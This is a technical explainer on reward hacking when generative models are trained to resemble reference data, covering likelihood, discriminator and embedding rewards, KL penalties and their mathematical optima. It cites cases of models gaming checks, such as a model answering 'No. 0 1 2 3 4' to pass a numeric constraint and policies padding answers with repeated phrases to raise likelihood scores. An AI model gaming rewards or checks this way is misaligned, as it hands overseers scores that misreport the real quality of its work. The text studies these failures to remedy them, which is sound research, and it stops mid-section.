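# Reward hacking when the reward is resemblance to reference data

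## Training a model to resemble reference data

Developers often train a generative model on examples of what they want, called reference data. These may be stories by human writers, recordings of piano playing, the steering of a skilled driver or the answers of a stronger model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to predict each example piece by piece. They can also score the model's output by how closely it resembles the reference data, and train the model to raise that score, called a resemblance reward. The score stands in for what the developers want, but a model can often raise it in ways they do not want, such as by repeating a phrase or padding an answer. Researchers call this reward hacking.

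### A model that writes stories

Suppose a developer wants a language model to write stories the way people do. The developer has 25,000 writing prompts, each paired with a story that a person wrote in reply, but no program that can check whether a story is good. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used almost exactly this kind of data, pairing prompts from Reddit with replies that other users had scored highly.

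A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole story is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Given a prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible stories, which is called a policy in reinforcement learning. In driving or robotics, the policy is a distribution over actions in each situation.

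A reward is a number that some procedure assigns to an output. Reinforcement learning repeats a short cycle: the policy generates stories, the reward function scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring stories more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. The cycle pushes up the expected reward,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

which is the average score of the stories $y$ that the policy $\pi$ writes for a prompt $x$. If two stories get the same number, training treats them as equally good, however different a reader would find them.

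The usual update rule for language models is now group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of outputs for the same prompt, 64 of them in the original runs. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four stories score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the average is 0.3, so the update makes the last story more likely, makes the first two less likely and leaves the third about as likely as before. Earlier methods trained an extra network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO does not need one, which saves memory, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Dividing by the standard deviation matters for reward hacking because it magnifies small differences in reward. If the scores in a group differ only in the third decimal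 place, because of some trivial feature of the text, the update reinforces that feature as strongly as if it had changed the reward a great deal.

### Why builders reward resemblance

When a program can check an answer, as unit tests check code, builders reward the model for passing the check. Gurung and Lapata (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* that correctness is ill-defined for stories, and that large labelled collections of story continuations are hard to assemble. A builder could write rules for the parts of a story that a program can check, such as length or a required word, but the model might satisfy the rules and neglect everything else. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 Pro for an explanation and required the reply to contain exactly five numbers.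 The model returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the check. Judge models rated that reply 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for its reply to the same request without the constraint. When Yoon and colleagues trained five smaller model configurations with such checks as the reward, the average constraint score rose from 27 to 45 out of 100, while rated quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

A judge model could score the whole story instead, but *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf judges systematically underrated expert human writing relative to fluent machine prose. Training on such scores would teach a policy to write worse. Builders can also pay people to compare outputs, which is slow and expensive. Many tasks that no program can check already have large numbers of demonstrations, such as the highly upvoted Stack Exchange answers mentioned in *Escaping the Verifier*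 (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025).

Demonstrations also carry standards that their authors could not easily put into words. Two studies comparing human and AI prose support this. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert judges preferred the human excerpt on quality in 82.7% of comparisons when the AI worked from a prompt. After the AI was fine-tuned on an author's books, both experts and lay readers preferred its excerpts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found the same reversal. Readers with graduate training in writing chose the prompted AI's text with a probability between 0.17 and 0.43. For the fine-tuned AI, the probability was 0.74 on fidelity to the author's style and 0.58 on quality. Neither study tested a resemblance reward, so their results are evidence about what examples can convey, but not about how well a score captures it.

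Fine-tuning does not always work this well, which is one reason to use a reward. When Damani and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on their Reddit stories, its output matched human stories on the surface but lost coherence and got stuck in loops, and it won fewer comparisons against human stories than it had before fine-tuning. The usual explanation is that the model always continues a human's text during fine-tuning but continues its own text afterwards, so small errors compound. Reinforcement learning largely removes this mismatch by training the model on text it has written itself, but it requires a way to score that text.

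### Three families of resemblance reward

**Likelihood under a fixed model.** The builder takes a language model trained on good stories and uses it to compute the probability of each story that the policy writes. The likelihood reward is the logarithm of that probability. It is zero for a text with probability 1 and becomes more negative as the text becomes less probable. A high average log-probability per token is equivalent to a low perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts a text. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, built a reward of this kind for writing. They fine-tuned a model on half of a collection of 20,000 high-quality pieces, took prompts from the other half, and rewarded each token by its log-probability under the fine-tuned model.

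**A discriminator's score.** A discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell the reference data from the policy's outputs. Its estimate of the probability that a story is human can serve as the reward. Damani and colleagues multiplied this probability by a separate reward for quality. The builder can train the discriminator once and freeze it, or keep training it on the policy's latest outputs. In Cai and colleagues' variant, a critic model receives an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question and tries to identify the expert's. The policy earns a reward when the critic picks wrongly and a smaller one when the critic declares a tie.

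**Similarity of embeddings.** An encoder is a network that turns a text, image or sound into a vector, its embedding, and learns to place inputs with similar content close together. The reward is the similarity between the embeddings of the output and a reference, usually the cosine of the angle between them. This reward is attractive because it depends more on meaning than on wording. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) uses it so that a faithful paraphrase of the reference counts as equally valid. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, used it to train a model to explain answers to questions from the Italian medical-school entrance examination, with a tutor's explanation as the reference for each question. Judge models ranked this model's explanations above those of every alternative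 in the comparison, including one trained on a judge model's own scores. But Pappone and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could game the encoder in ways they had not foreseen.

### Reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected reward of a policy under the proxy, the reward that training optimises, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected reward under the true objective. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

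$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

This means that some change of policy improves the score but makes the real result worse. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room equally. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms, though the owner prefers the second result. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot must clean each room completely or not at all, because no change in which rooms it cleans can then raise the proxy reward and lower the true value.

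Such safe simplifications are fragile. Skalse and colleagues proved that once the available policies include every randomised one, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. No one can expect a resemblance reward to rank every possible story-writing policy exactly as readers would, so resemblance rewards are hackable in this strict sense. But the theorem guarantees only that there are two policies where one earns more resemblance reward and readers prefer the other. Training may never move from the policy readers prefer to the one with the higher reward.

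Deciding whether hacking has happened requires a baseline. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a base policy, and counts a policy that is optimal for the proxy as reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy did. For the story writer, the natural base policy is the model before reinforcement learning. In practice, people also use the term for runs in which the reward rises but the stories don't improve, since the training has then improved only the score.

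Resemblance rewards go wrong for two reasons. One is an unwanted maximum, where the reward measures exactly what it is defined to measure, but the highest-scoring outputs are not what anyone wants. Likelihood is the standard example. The log-probability that a fixed model gives a story can be computed exactly, but good stories are not the most predictable strings of words, and a policy that maximises likelihood moves towards predictable ones. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded average log-likelihood directly, the policy produced repeated phrases, which raised the likelihood without improving the answers. Wang, Hou and colleagues found that their writing model drifted towards formulaic text, and showed that the policy that maximises their reward always picks the most probable token.

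The other reason is that a trained network can mistakenly give a bad output a high score. A discriminator learns from a particular set of human and machine stories, so its scores are unreliable for text unlike either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how a high score goes with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, a student model trained against a frozen discriminator started writing greatly overlong answers after only about 300 steps. An encoder makes a comparable error when it gives nearly the same vector to a sound explanation and a spoiled one.

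A perfect network would eliminate scoring errors but could still have an unwanted maximum. A perfect discriminator would reject the overlong answers, but a perfect model of human stories would still give some stories a higher probability than others, and a likelihood reward would still push the policy to write the most probable one every time. More data and a larger network therefore help only with scoring errors. Real cases can involve both problems, because the fixed model behind a likelihood reward is itself a trained network, and part of the high probability it gives to repetition may be an error in its estimate of how people write.

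### The KL penalty

The commonest safeguard is to charge the policy for moving away from where it started. The builder keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much higher the log-probability of the policy's outputs is, on average, under the policy than under the frozen copy. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the frozen copy, and its value varies widely between projects. DeepSeekMath used 0.04, Pappone and colleagues used 0.05, and Damani and colleagues used 0.001 for their stories. When $\beta$ is zero, the starting model does not appear in the objective, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*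 (2026) notes.

The usual reason for the penalty, given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy maximising a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained and where the language is known to be reasonable. It also slows mode collapse, in which the policy concentrates on a few outputs. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) proves for path-finding tasks that the penalty preserves some of the starting model's diversity but lowers training accuracy, and that it can hinder learning when the starting model is weak.

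The penalty for departing from the starting model did little to keep stories human-like in Damani and colleagues' experiments. They rewarded a fine-tuned model for winning a judge's comparisons and tried penalties of increasing strength. Even with the strongest penalty, ten times their usual value, the stories were further from human ones than those of a policy trained with a discriminator. They attribute this to the penalty adding up differences token by token, while tone, pacing and plot belong to the story as a whole. A story can change in these respects and still incur little penalty if it keeps the starting model's vocabulary and local patterns.

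## What each reward favours when it is maximised

Before training anything, a builder can calculate which policy would maximise a reward, under the generous assumptions that the model, discriminator or encoder behind the reward makes no errors and that the policy can become any distribution over outputs. Any problem that remains under these assumptions arises because the policy that maximises the reward is not one the builder wants.

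One small example can illustrate most of the rewards. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, A, B and C, and people write them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Call this reference distribution $p$. A policy $\pi$ that resembled people perfectly would write them with the same probabilities.

For any fixed reward, the expected reward $\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$ is a weighted average, so it is largest when the policy $\pi$ always produces the highest-scoring output, or some mixture of the top scorers if several tie. Which output scores highest depends on the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) observes that maximising reward alone unavoidably collapses a language model's distribution. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure towards collapse comes from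 the expected-reward objective itself, and a KL penalty only opposes it.

### Likelihood and the most probable output

The likelihood reward, $r(y) = \log p(y)$, is highest for the most probable output, or mode, which is A in the example. A policy that always writes A gets an average reward of $\log 0.5 = -0.69$, while a policy that writes each output as often as people do gets only $-1.03$.

The example with three replies understates the problem, because A is at least a common reply. In a long sequence, the mode may be something nobody ever produces. The standard illustration, which *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) traces to Yung in 2017, is a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time. In 100 flips, a sequence with $h$ heads has probability $0.6^{h}\,0.4^{100-h}$, so the mode is 100 heads. Its log-probability is $-0.51$ nats per flip (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms), against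 $-0.67$ for a sequence with 60 heads. Over 100 flips, the all-heads sequence is therefore about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are about $10^{28}$ sequences with 60 heads and only one with 100. The number of heads falls between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time, and 100 heads comes up roughly once in $10^{22}$ attempts.

In information theory, the sequences a person would expect to see are called the typical set. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) defines it as the sequences whose average negative log-probability per symbol is close to the entropy, which is the average over all random draws (0.67 nats for this coin). *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) states that, however narrow the tolerance, a long enough random sequence falls inside the set with probability close to 1. The all-heads sequence lies outside. A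 likelihood reward favours leaving the typical set, since turning any tail into a head adds 0.41 nats, and the reward keeps rising until no tails remain.

The most likely text becomes less typical as length grows. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of 20 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. All heads is the most likely sequence, but its probability is only 0.08%, while sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads have a combined probability of more than 53%. A story has hundreds of tokens, so the effect should be stronger. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) proves that texts with abnormally low perplexity under a model, which are the texts a likelihood reward favours, make up an exponentially vanishing fraction of all grammatical texts.

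This does not make the mode bad in itself. *Making the Most of your Model* calls the coin result a benign curiosity, because no sequence of flips is better or worse than another. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses probability to explain why a random draw misses the mode, and a separate argument about meaning to explain why nobody would want it. The probability argument is enough for a builder whose aim is resemblance, because a policy that produces only the mode does not resemble the data, whatever the mode is.

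### Adding the policy's entropy

The missing ingredient is a payment for variety. The entropy of the policy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, is zero when the policy always gives the same output and largest when it gives all outputs equally often. Adding it to the likelihood reward gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log p(y)] + H(\pi) = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p),$$

an identity that *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a lemma. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the unique optimum is now $p$. In the example, always writing A scores $-0.69 + 0 = -0.69$. Choosing evenly among the three replies scores $-1.17 + 1.10 = -0.07$. Copying the human probabilities scores $-1.03 + 1.03 = 0$, the best possible.

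The optimum matches the human distribution only if the weight on the entropy is exactly 1. By the same algebra, a weight of $\tau$ gives an optimum proportional to $p(y)^{1/\tau}$, so a weight of 0.5 squares the human probabilities before renormalising them. A small entropy bonus, added only to keep the policy exploring, barely moves the optimum away from the mode.

The divergence in the identity is the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own outputs. The forward KL averages over the reference data:

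$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\log p(y) - \log \pi(y)\big].$$

Supervised fine-tuning minimises this one, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. Fine-tuning and the likelihood reward have different optima, although people describe both as maximising likelihood. Fine-tuning takes texts that people wrote and raises their probability under the policy. Its optimum is $p$, and a policy that never writes B has an infinite loss because people do write B. The likelihood reward takes texts that the policy wrote and looks up their probability under a fixed model. Its optimum is the mode, so a policy loses nothing by never writing B.

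Reverse KL is usually called "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mode-covering". *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether these labels hold depends on how flexible the fitted distribution is. A single bell curve fitted to a target with two humps settled on one hump under reverse KL and stretched across both under forward KL. A flexible distribution came close to the whole target under either divergence. In theory, then, a large language model trained on reverse KL need not lose any variety.

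Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, examined a small student model whose reward for each token was the teacher's log-probability minus the student's own, an estimate of the negative reverse KL. The student was markedly uncertain at only 6.8% of tokens, compared with 18.5% for the teacher. The expected reward is highest when the student matches the teacher, but training did not reach that optimum. One likely reason is that the reward carries no information about outputs the student has stopped producing.

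### A likelihood bonus beside a KL penalty

With the usual KL penalty to a starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ added to the reward, the problem still has an exact solution. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) writes it as an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

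Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. On the right-hand side, only the divergence from $\pi^*$ depends on the policy, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. GX-Chen and colleagues point out how steep this growth is. At $\beta = 0.001$, the value Damani and colleagues used for their stories, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two otherwise equal outputs $e^{100}$ (more than $10^{43}$) times as likely as the other.

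Now let the reward include a likelihood bonus, $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, measured by the same model that anchors the penalty. This happens when a builder uses one good language model both as the scorer and as the starting point. The exponential factor becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, and the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}.$$

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *Verbalized Sampling* to explain why chat models repeat themselves. They found evidence that human raters apply such a bonus without being asked to. Minus the KL divergence is the sum of a likelihood reward and an entropy reward, with equal weights. The bonus increases the weight on likelihood but not on entropy, which sharpens the distribution.

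With the three replies as the starting model, $\alpha = \beta$ gives a power of 2, which changes the probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. With $\alpha = 5\beta$ the power is 6, and the probabilities become 0.95, 0.04 and 0.004. When $\beta$ is 0.04, as in DeepSeekMath, a bonus of $\alpha = 0.2$ is enough to produce this second result. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that a KL penalty prevents complete collapse, since every output that starts with some probability still has some at the optimum. The guarantee holds here but offers little protection, because C's probability still falls from 0.2 to 0.004.

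Sharpening that looks mild on three replies becomes severe over a long text. Squaring the probabilities of the 60% coin turns it into a 69% coin. For the original coin, 69 heads in 100 flips would be a little unusual. In 1,000 flips, the sharpened coin gives about 692 heads, six standard deviations above the original's average of 600, and almost every sequence it produces lies outside the original's typical set.

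Adding a task reward to the bonus does not remove the effect. Zhang and colleagues show that the task reward multiplies the sharpened distribution by an exponential factor. Stories of equal quality get the same factor, so their relative probabilities are still those of the sharpened distribution. Without a bonus, outputs with equal reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model. A negative bonus flattens the distribution, and at $\alpha = -\beta$ the power is zero and all outputs become equally likely. Applying this to every output would make gibberish as likely as prose, so GX-Chen and colleagues apply it only to outputs whose task reward exceeds a threshold.

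### A discriminator's ratio

A discriminator compares two distributions, so its score depends on the policy whose outputs it saw in training. Call that policy's distribution $q$. If the builder shows the discriminator equal numbers of human and machine outputs, a particular output $y$ contributes

$$p(y)\log D(y) + q(y)\log\big(1-D(y)\big)$$

to the quantity that the discriminator's training maximises. Setting the derivative, $p/D - q/(1-D)$, to zero gives the optimal discriminator,

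$$D^*(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y)+q(y)},$$

which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, derived when they introduced the method. The logarithm of its odds, $\log\frac{D^*}{1-D^*}$, equals $\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$. This log-ratio is positive for outputs that people produce more often than the policy and negative for outputs that the policy produces more often than people. As *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) puts it, a large discriminator output marks a place where the model's density is too low. The score is a correction to one particular policy. It is not an opinion of how human an output is.

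If the discriminator is frozen, the reward keeps pushing the policy in the same direction even after the original mismatch has been corrected. Suppose the starting policy is $q_0 = (0.6, 0.35, 0.05)$, which is fairly close to the human distribution $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$.

| Reply | Human $p$ | Starting policy $q_0$ | $D^*$ | $\log(p/q_0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.46 | −0.15 |
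| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.39 |

The policy produces C less often than people do, so C scores highest. A policy that matches people exactly gets an average log-ratio of 0.14, while one that always writes C gets 1.39. Maximising the reward therefore puts all the probability on C, the reply that people use least. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) state the general result in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, which is that the best generator against any fixed discriminator produces a single point. Rewarding $D$ instead of the log-ratio favours the same policy here, because both rank the outputs in the same order.

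Maximising the ratio can lead to a stranger output than the mode. Maximising likelihood at least leads to an output that is common under the reference model, but the ratio ignores how common an output is. If people make a spelling mistake once in a million replies and the starting policy makes it once in a billion, the mistake has a log-ratio of 6.9, higher than anything in the table. The discriminator is right to score it highly, because the mistake is strong evidence of a human author.

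A co-trained discriminator keeps $q$ equal to the current policy. The average log-ratio is then $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log p - \log \pi]$, minus the reverse KL again, and its optimum is $p$. Other functions of the discriminator's output lead to other divergences with the same optimum, as Damani and colleagues work out. When the reward is $D$ itself, the average reward is

$$\tfrac12 - \tfrac14\,\Delta(p,\pi),$$

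where $\Delta$, the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, sums $(p-\pi)^2/(p+\pi)$ over all outputs. They chose this form because it stays between 0 and 1. (The range and sign of a reward also matter in tasks where the policy can end an episode early.) The formula provides a cheap check as well. Against an up-to-date, optimal discriminator, no policy can average more than 0.5. The starting policy in the table earns 0.47, while always writing C against the frozen discriminator earns 0.80. A sustained average above 0.5 therefore means that the discriminator is out of date or wrong.

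Training may not reach $p$ even though $p$ is the optimum. If the policy moves all the way to C before the discriminator's next update, C is over-produced and A and B are missing, so the updated discriminator rewards A and B more than C, and the policy swings to one of them. Metz and colleagues saw this on toy data with eight clusters arranged in a ring, where the generator moved from cluster to cluster and never covered them all. It spread out once each generator update accounted for how the discriminator would respond. Goodfellow and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that the policy changes only slightly between steps, and they warn against training the generator too long without updating the discriminator.

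The finished discriminator is also a poor reward to save and reuse. When the policy matches the data, the optimal discriminator outputs one half for every input, so the reward is constant. Any small differences left in a real network's outputs are noise, which GRPO would magnify when it divides by the standard deviation.

A KL penalty can rescue the frozen ratio, provided its weight is right. With the log-ratio as the reward and $q_0$ as the anchor, the optimum is

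$$\pi^*(y) \propto q_0(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{q_0(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ the two copies of $q_0$ cancel and $p$ remains. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) builds a method for image generators on this fact. A heavier penalty leaves the result between $q_0$ and $p$, and $\beta = 2$ gives 0.56, 0.33 and 0.10 for A, B and C. A lighter penalty moves the result past $p$, and $\beta = 0.5$ gives 0.28, 0.17 and 0.54. At $\beta = 0.04$ nearly all the mass is on C, so the penalty weights in ordinary use are far too small to recover $p$. The reward must also be the log-ratio, because $q_0$ does not cancel if the builder rewards $D$.

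### Similarity and the average of the references

For embedding similarity, scale every embedding to length 1, so that the cosine between two of them is their dot product. Let the references have embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$ and the output have embedding $v$. The average cosine is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n v\cdot e_i = v\cdot m, \qquad m = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e_i.$$

The score depends on the references only through their mean $m$, and it is highest when $v$ points in the same direction as $m$. If a comic story and a grim one written for the same prompt have embeddings at right angles, an output halfway between them scores 0.71. A copy of either story scores 1 against itself and 0 against the other, an average of 0.5. If some text has that in-between embedding, it therefore scores higher than both of the stories people wrote, even though neither author would have written it.

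If every pair of references has the same cosine similarity, the mean direction scores the square root of what a copy of one reference scores. For two references with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the mean scores 0.95 and a copy scores 0.90, so averaging is probably harmless. For 100 references at right angles, the mean scores 0.1 and a copy scores 0.01. Averaging does the most damage where people's answers vary most, as they do in fiction.

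When each prompt has a single reference, the reward is highest for a copy of that reference or anything else with the same embedding. But the policy is given only the prompt, and the reference is one of many replies that someone could have written. Unless the policy has memorised the training pairs, it can only maximise its expected similarity to a reply it cannot predict, and that expectation is highest at the mean direction of the possible replies. The reward therefore favours memorisation on prompts that training repeats and bland replies on new ones.

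Scoring each output against its nearest reference removes the averaging, since a copy of any reference then gets the full reward of 1. It does not encourage variety, because a policy that always copies the same reference gets the same reward. Beltran-Velez and colleagues remedy this more fully by training the discriminator on embeddings from a frozen encoder, so that it compares the whole distribution of embeddings with that of the reference data. They prove that, with the log-ratio reward and a penalty weight of 1, the optimal policy matches the reference distribution of embeddings with the smallest possible change to the starting model, measured by KL divergence. Differences that the encoder does not register stay as they were in the starting model.

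The remedies that restore variety are an entropy term, a KL penalty and a discriminator that keeps learning, and all three depend on how often the policy produces a given output. A score computed from the output alone cannot restore variety, however good the network that computes it.

| Reward | Exact optimum | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood under $p$ | Always the most probable output | Add the policy's entropy with weight 1; the optimum becomes $p$ |
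| Likelihood bonus $\alpha$ beside a KL penalty $\beta$ to the same model | That model's distribution to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$, renormalised | Drop the bonus |
| Log-ratio from a frozen discriminator | Always the output with the highest $p/q_0$ | KL penalty to $q_0$ with weight 1, or co-training |
| Log-ratio from a co-trained discriminator | $p$ | Small policy steps between discriminator updates |
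| Average cosine to several references | An output at their mean direction | Match the distribution of embeddings |
| Cosine to one known reference | A copy, or anything with the same embedding | Match the distribution of embeddings across many references |

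## Rewarding likelihood or low perplexity

A policy that maximises a likelihood reward always writes the most probable output, but the way the builder computes the score determines which output counts as most probable. The builder chooses whether to sum or average the tokens' log-probabilities, which model supplies them, and what that model reads before it scores the output. Each choice gives the policy a different way to exploit the reward.

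### Summing, averaging and conditioning

The log-probability of a whole output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. None of these can be above zero, so an extra token never raises the sum and almost always lowers it. Rewarding the sum therefore favours short outputs. Suppose a model gives the tokens of a good 200-token answer an average log-probability of −1.5, for a total of −300. An empty reply contains only the end-of-text token. Even if the model finds that token very unlikely, with a log-probability of −10, the empty reply scores far higher than the answer.

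Averaging per token reverses the result, because the empty reply now scores −10 and the answer scores −1.5. But the policy can raise its average by adding text that is easy to predict. If it follows the answer with 1,000 tokens of a repeated phrase at −0.1 each, the average rises to −0.33, although the answer is no better.

Researchers found these shortcuts years ago by searching trained models for their most probable outputs. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) found through exhaustive search that a translation model's most probable output was the empty translation for more than half of the test sentences. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) showed that searching for high-probability text produces bland, repetitive text, and that a phrase becomes more probable each time it repeats. In dialogue, *A Diversity-Promoting Objective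 Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li et al., 2016) found that models tended to answer "I don't know" to any question, because that reply is fairly probable after almost anything. When a model is only used to generate text, its users can avoid these problems by sampling tokens at random instead of searching for the most probable ones. Sampling doesn't prevent them under a likelihood reward, because training changes the policy until its samples are predictable too.

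The scoring model can be a frozen copy of the starting model or a model fine-tuned on good examples, as Wang, Hou and colleagues did for writing. If the current policy scores its own outputs, it can raise its reward without changing what it writes, by becoming more confident. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) reviews rewards built on a model's own confidence and concludes that they tend to end in reward hacking or a loss of diversity.

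The score also depends on the prompt given to the scoring model. Without a prompt, fluent text on the wrong subject scores as well as a relevant answer. If the prompt includes formatting constraints, the score partly reflects how well the text suits the format. Yoon and colleagues wanted to measure only whether a response answered the question, so they removed those constraints from the request before giving it to the scoring model.

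### A direct likelihood bonus

Yoon and colleagues turned to likelihood to repair the damage described earlier, where training on automatic constraint checks produced responses that passed the checks and said little. They explain what the checks leave out with Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and a response $y$,

$$\log p(y \mid x,c) = \log p(c \mid y,x) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x).$$

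The last term is the same for every response. The checks are a proxy for the first term on the right, which concerns whether the response meets the constraints. The reward has no proxy for the second term, the probability of the response given the request alone.

The obvious repair is to add the missing term. Let $\ell(y)$ be the average log-probability per token that the frozen starting model gives the response after reading only the request. The reward becomes

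$$r(y) = r_{\text{check}}(y) + \alpha\,e^{\ell(y)} \quad \text{if } r_{\text{check}}(y) > 0,$$

where $r_{\text{check}}$ is the fraction of constraints that the response satisfies. A response that satisfies none gets nothing. The exponential turns the average log-probability into a number between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ was 0.1, so the bonus could never exceed a tenth of the reward for passing every check.

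Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with this reward, using GRPO and eight responses per prompt. The average log-likelihood, which the bonus rewarded, rose from −1.50 to −0.68. Quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol judged on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, close to the limit of 2,048, so many responses probably ran on until they were cut off. Responses also became more repetitive, with the share of two-token sequences that were unique falling from 0.713 to 0.177. Averaging the log-likelihood lets long, repetitive text score well, and the policy learned to produce it even though the reward still included the constraint checks.

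The bonus that caused this was tiny. It comes to 0.022 and 0.051 at the two average log-likelihoods, a difference of less than 0.03 in a reward that can reach 1.1. This was probably enough because of how GRPO scales rewards. When all eight responses to a prompt pass the same checks, their rewards differ only in the likelihood term, and GRPO rescales that difference to the same size however small $\alpha$ is.

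### Paying only inside a band

Their remedy, Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following (CALIF), stops rewarding likelihood once it reaches an ordinary level. Before training, the starting model writes two responses to each prompt, one to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. The starting model then scores both while reading only the request, which gives a lower bound $\ell_0$ from the constrained response and an upper bound $\ell_1$ from the unconstrained one. During training the reward is

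$$r(y) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{check}}(y) & \text{if } \ell(y) < \ell_0,\\ r_{\text{check}}(y) + \alpha & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell(y) \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r_{\text{check}}(y) > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A response below the band is still rewarded for the constraints it satisfies but gets no bonus, since it may answer the request less well than the starting model did. A response above the band gets no reward, even if it satisfies every constraint. Occasionally the constrained response is the more likely of the two, so there is no band. The policy then earns the ordinary check reward up to $\ell_1$ and nothing above it.

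The upper bound comes from a random draw from the starting model, so it reflects a likelihood typical of that model's answers to the prompt. A separate band for each prompt is also more discriminating than one threshold for all prompts. In one example, the judge gave 7 out of 10 to a CALIF-trained model's explanation of relativistic speed. The explanation's log-likelihood was −0.84, not far below the repetitive policy's average of −0.68.

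Yoon and colleagues removed each bound in turn on the same small model:

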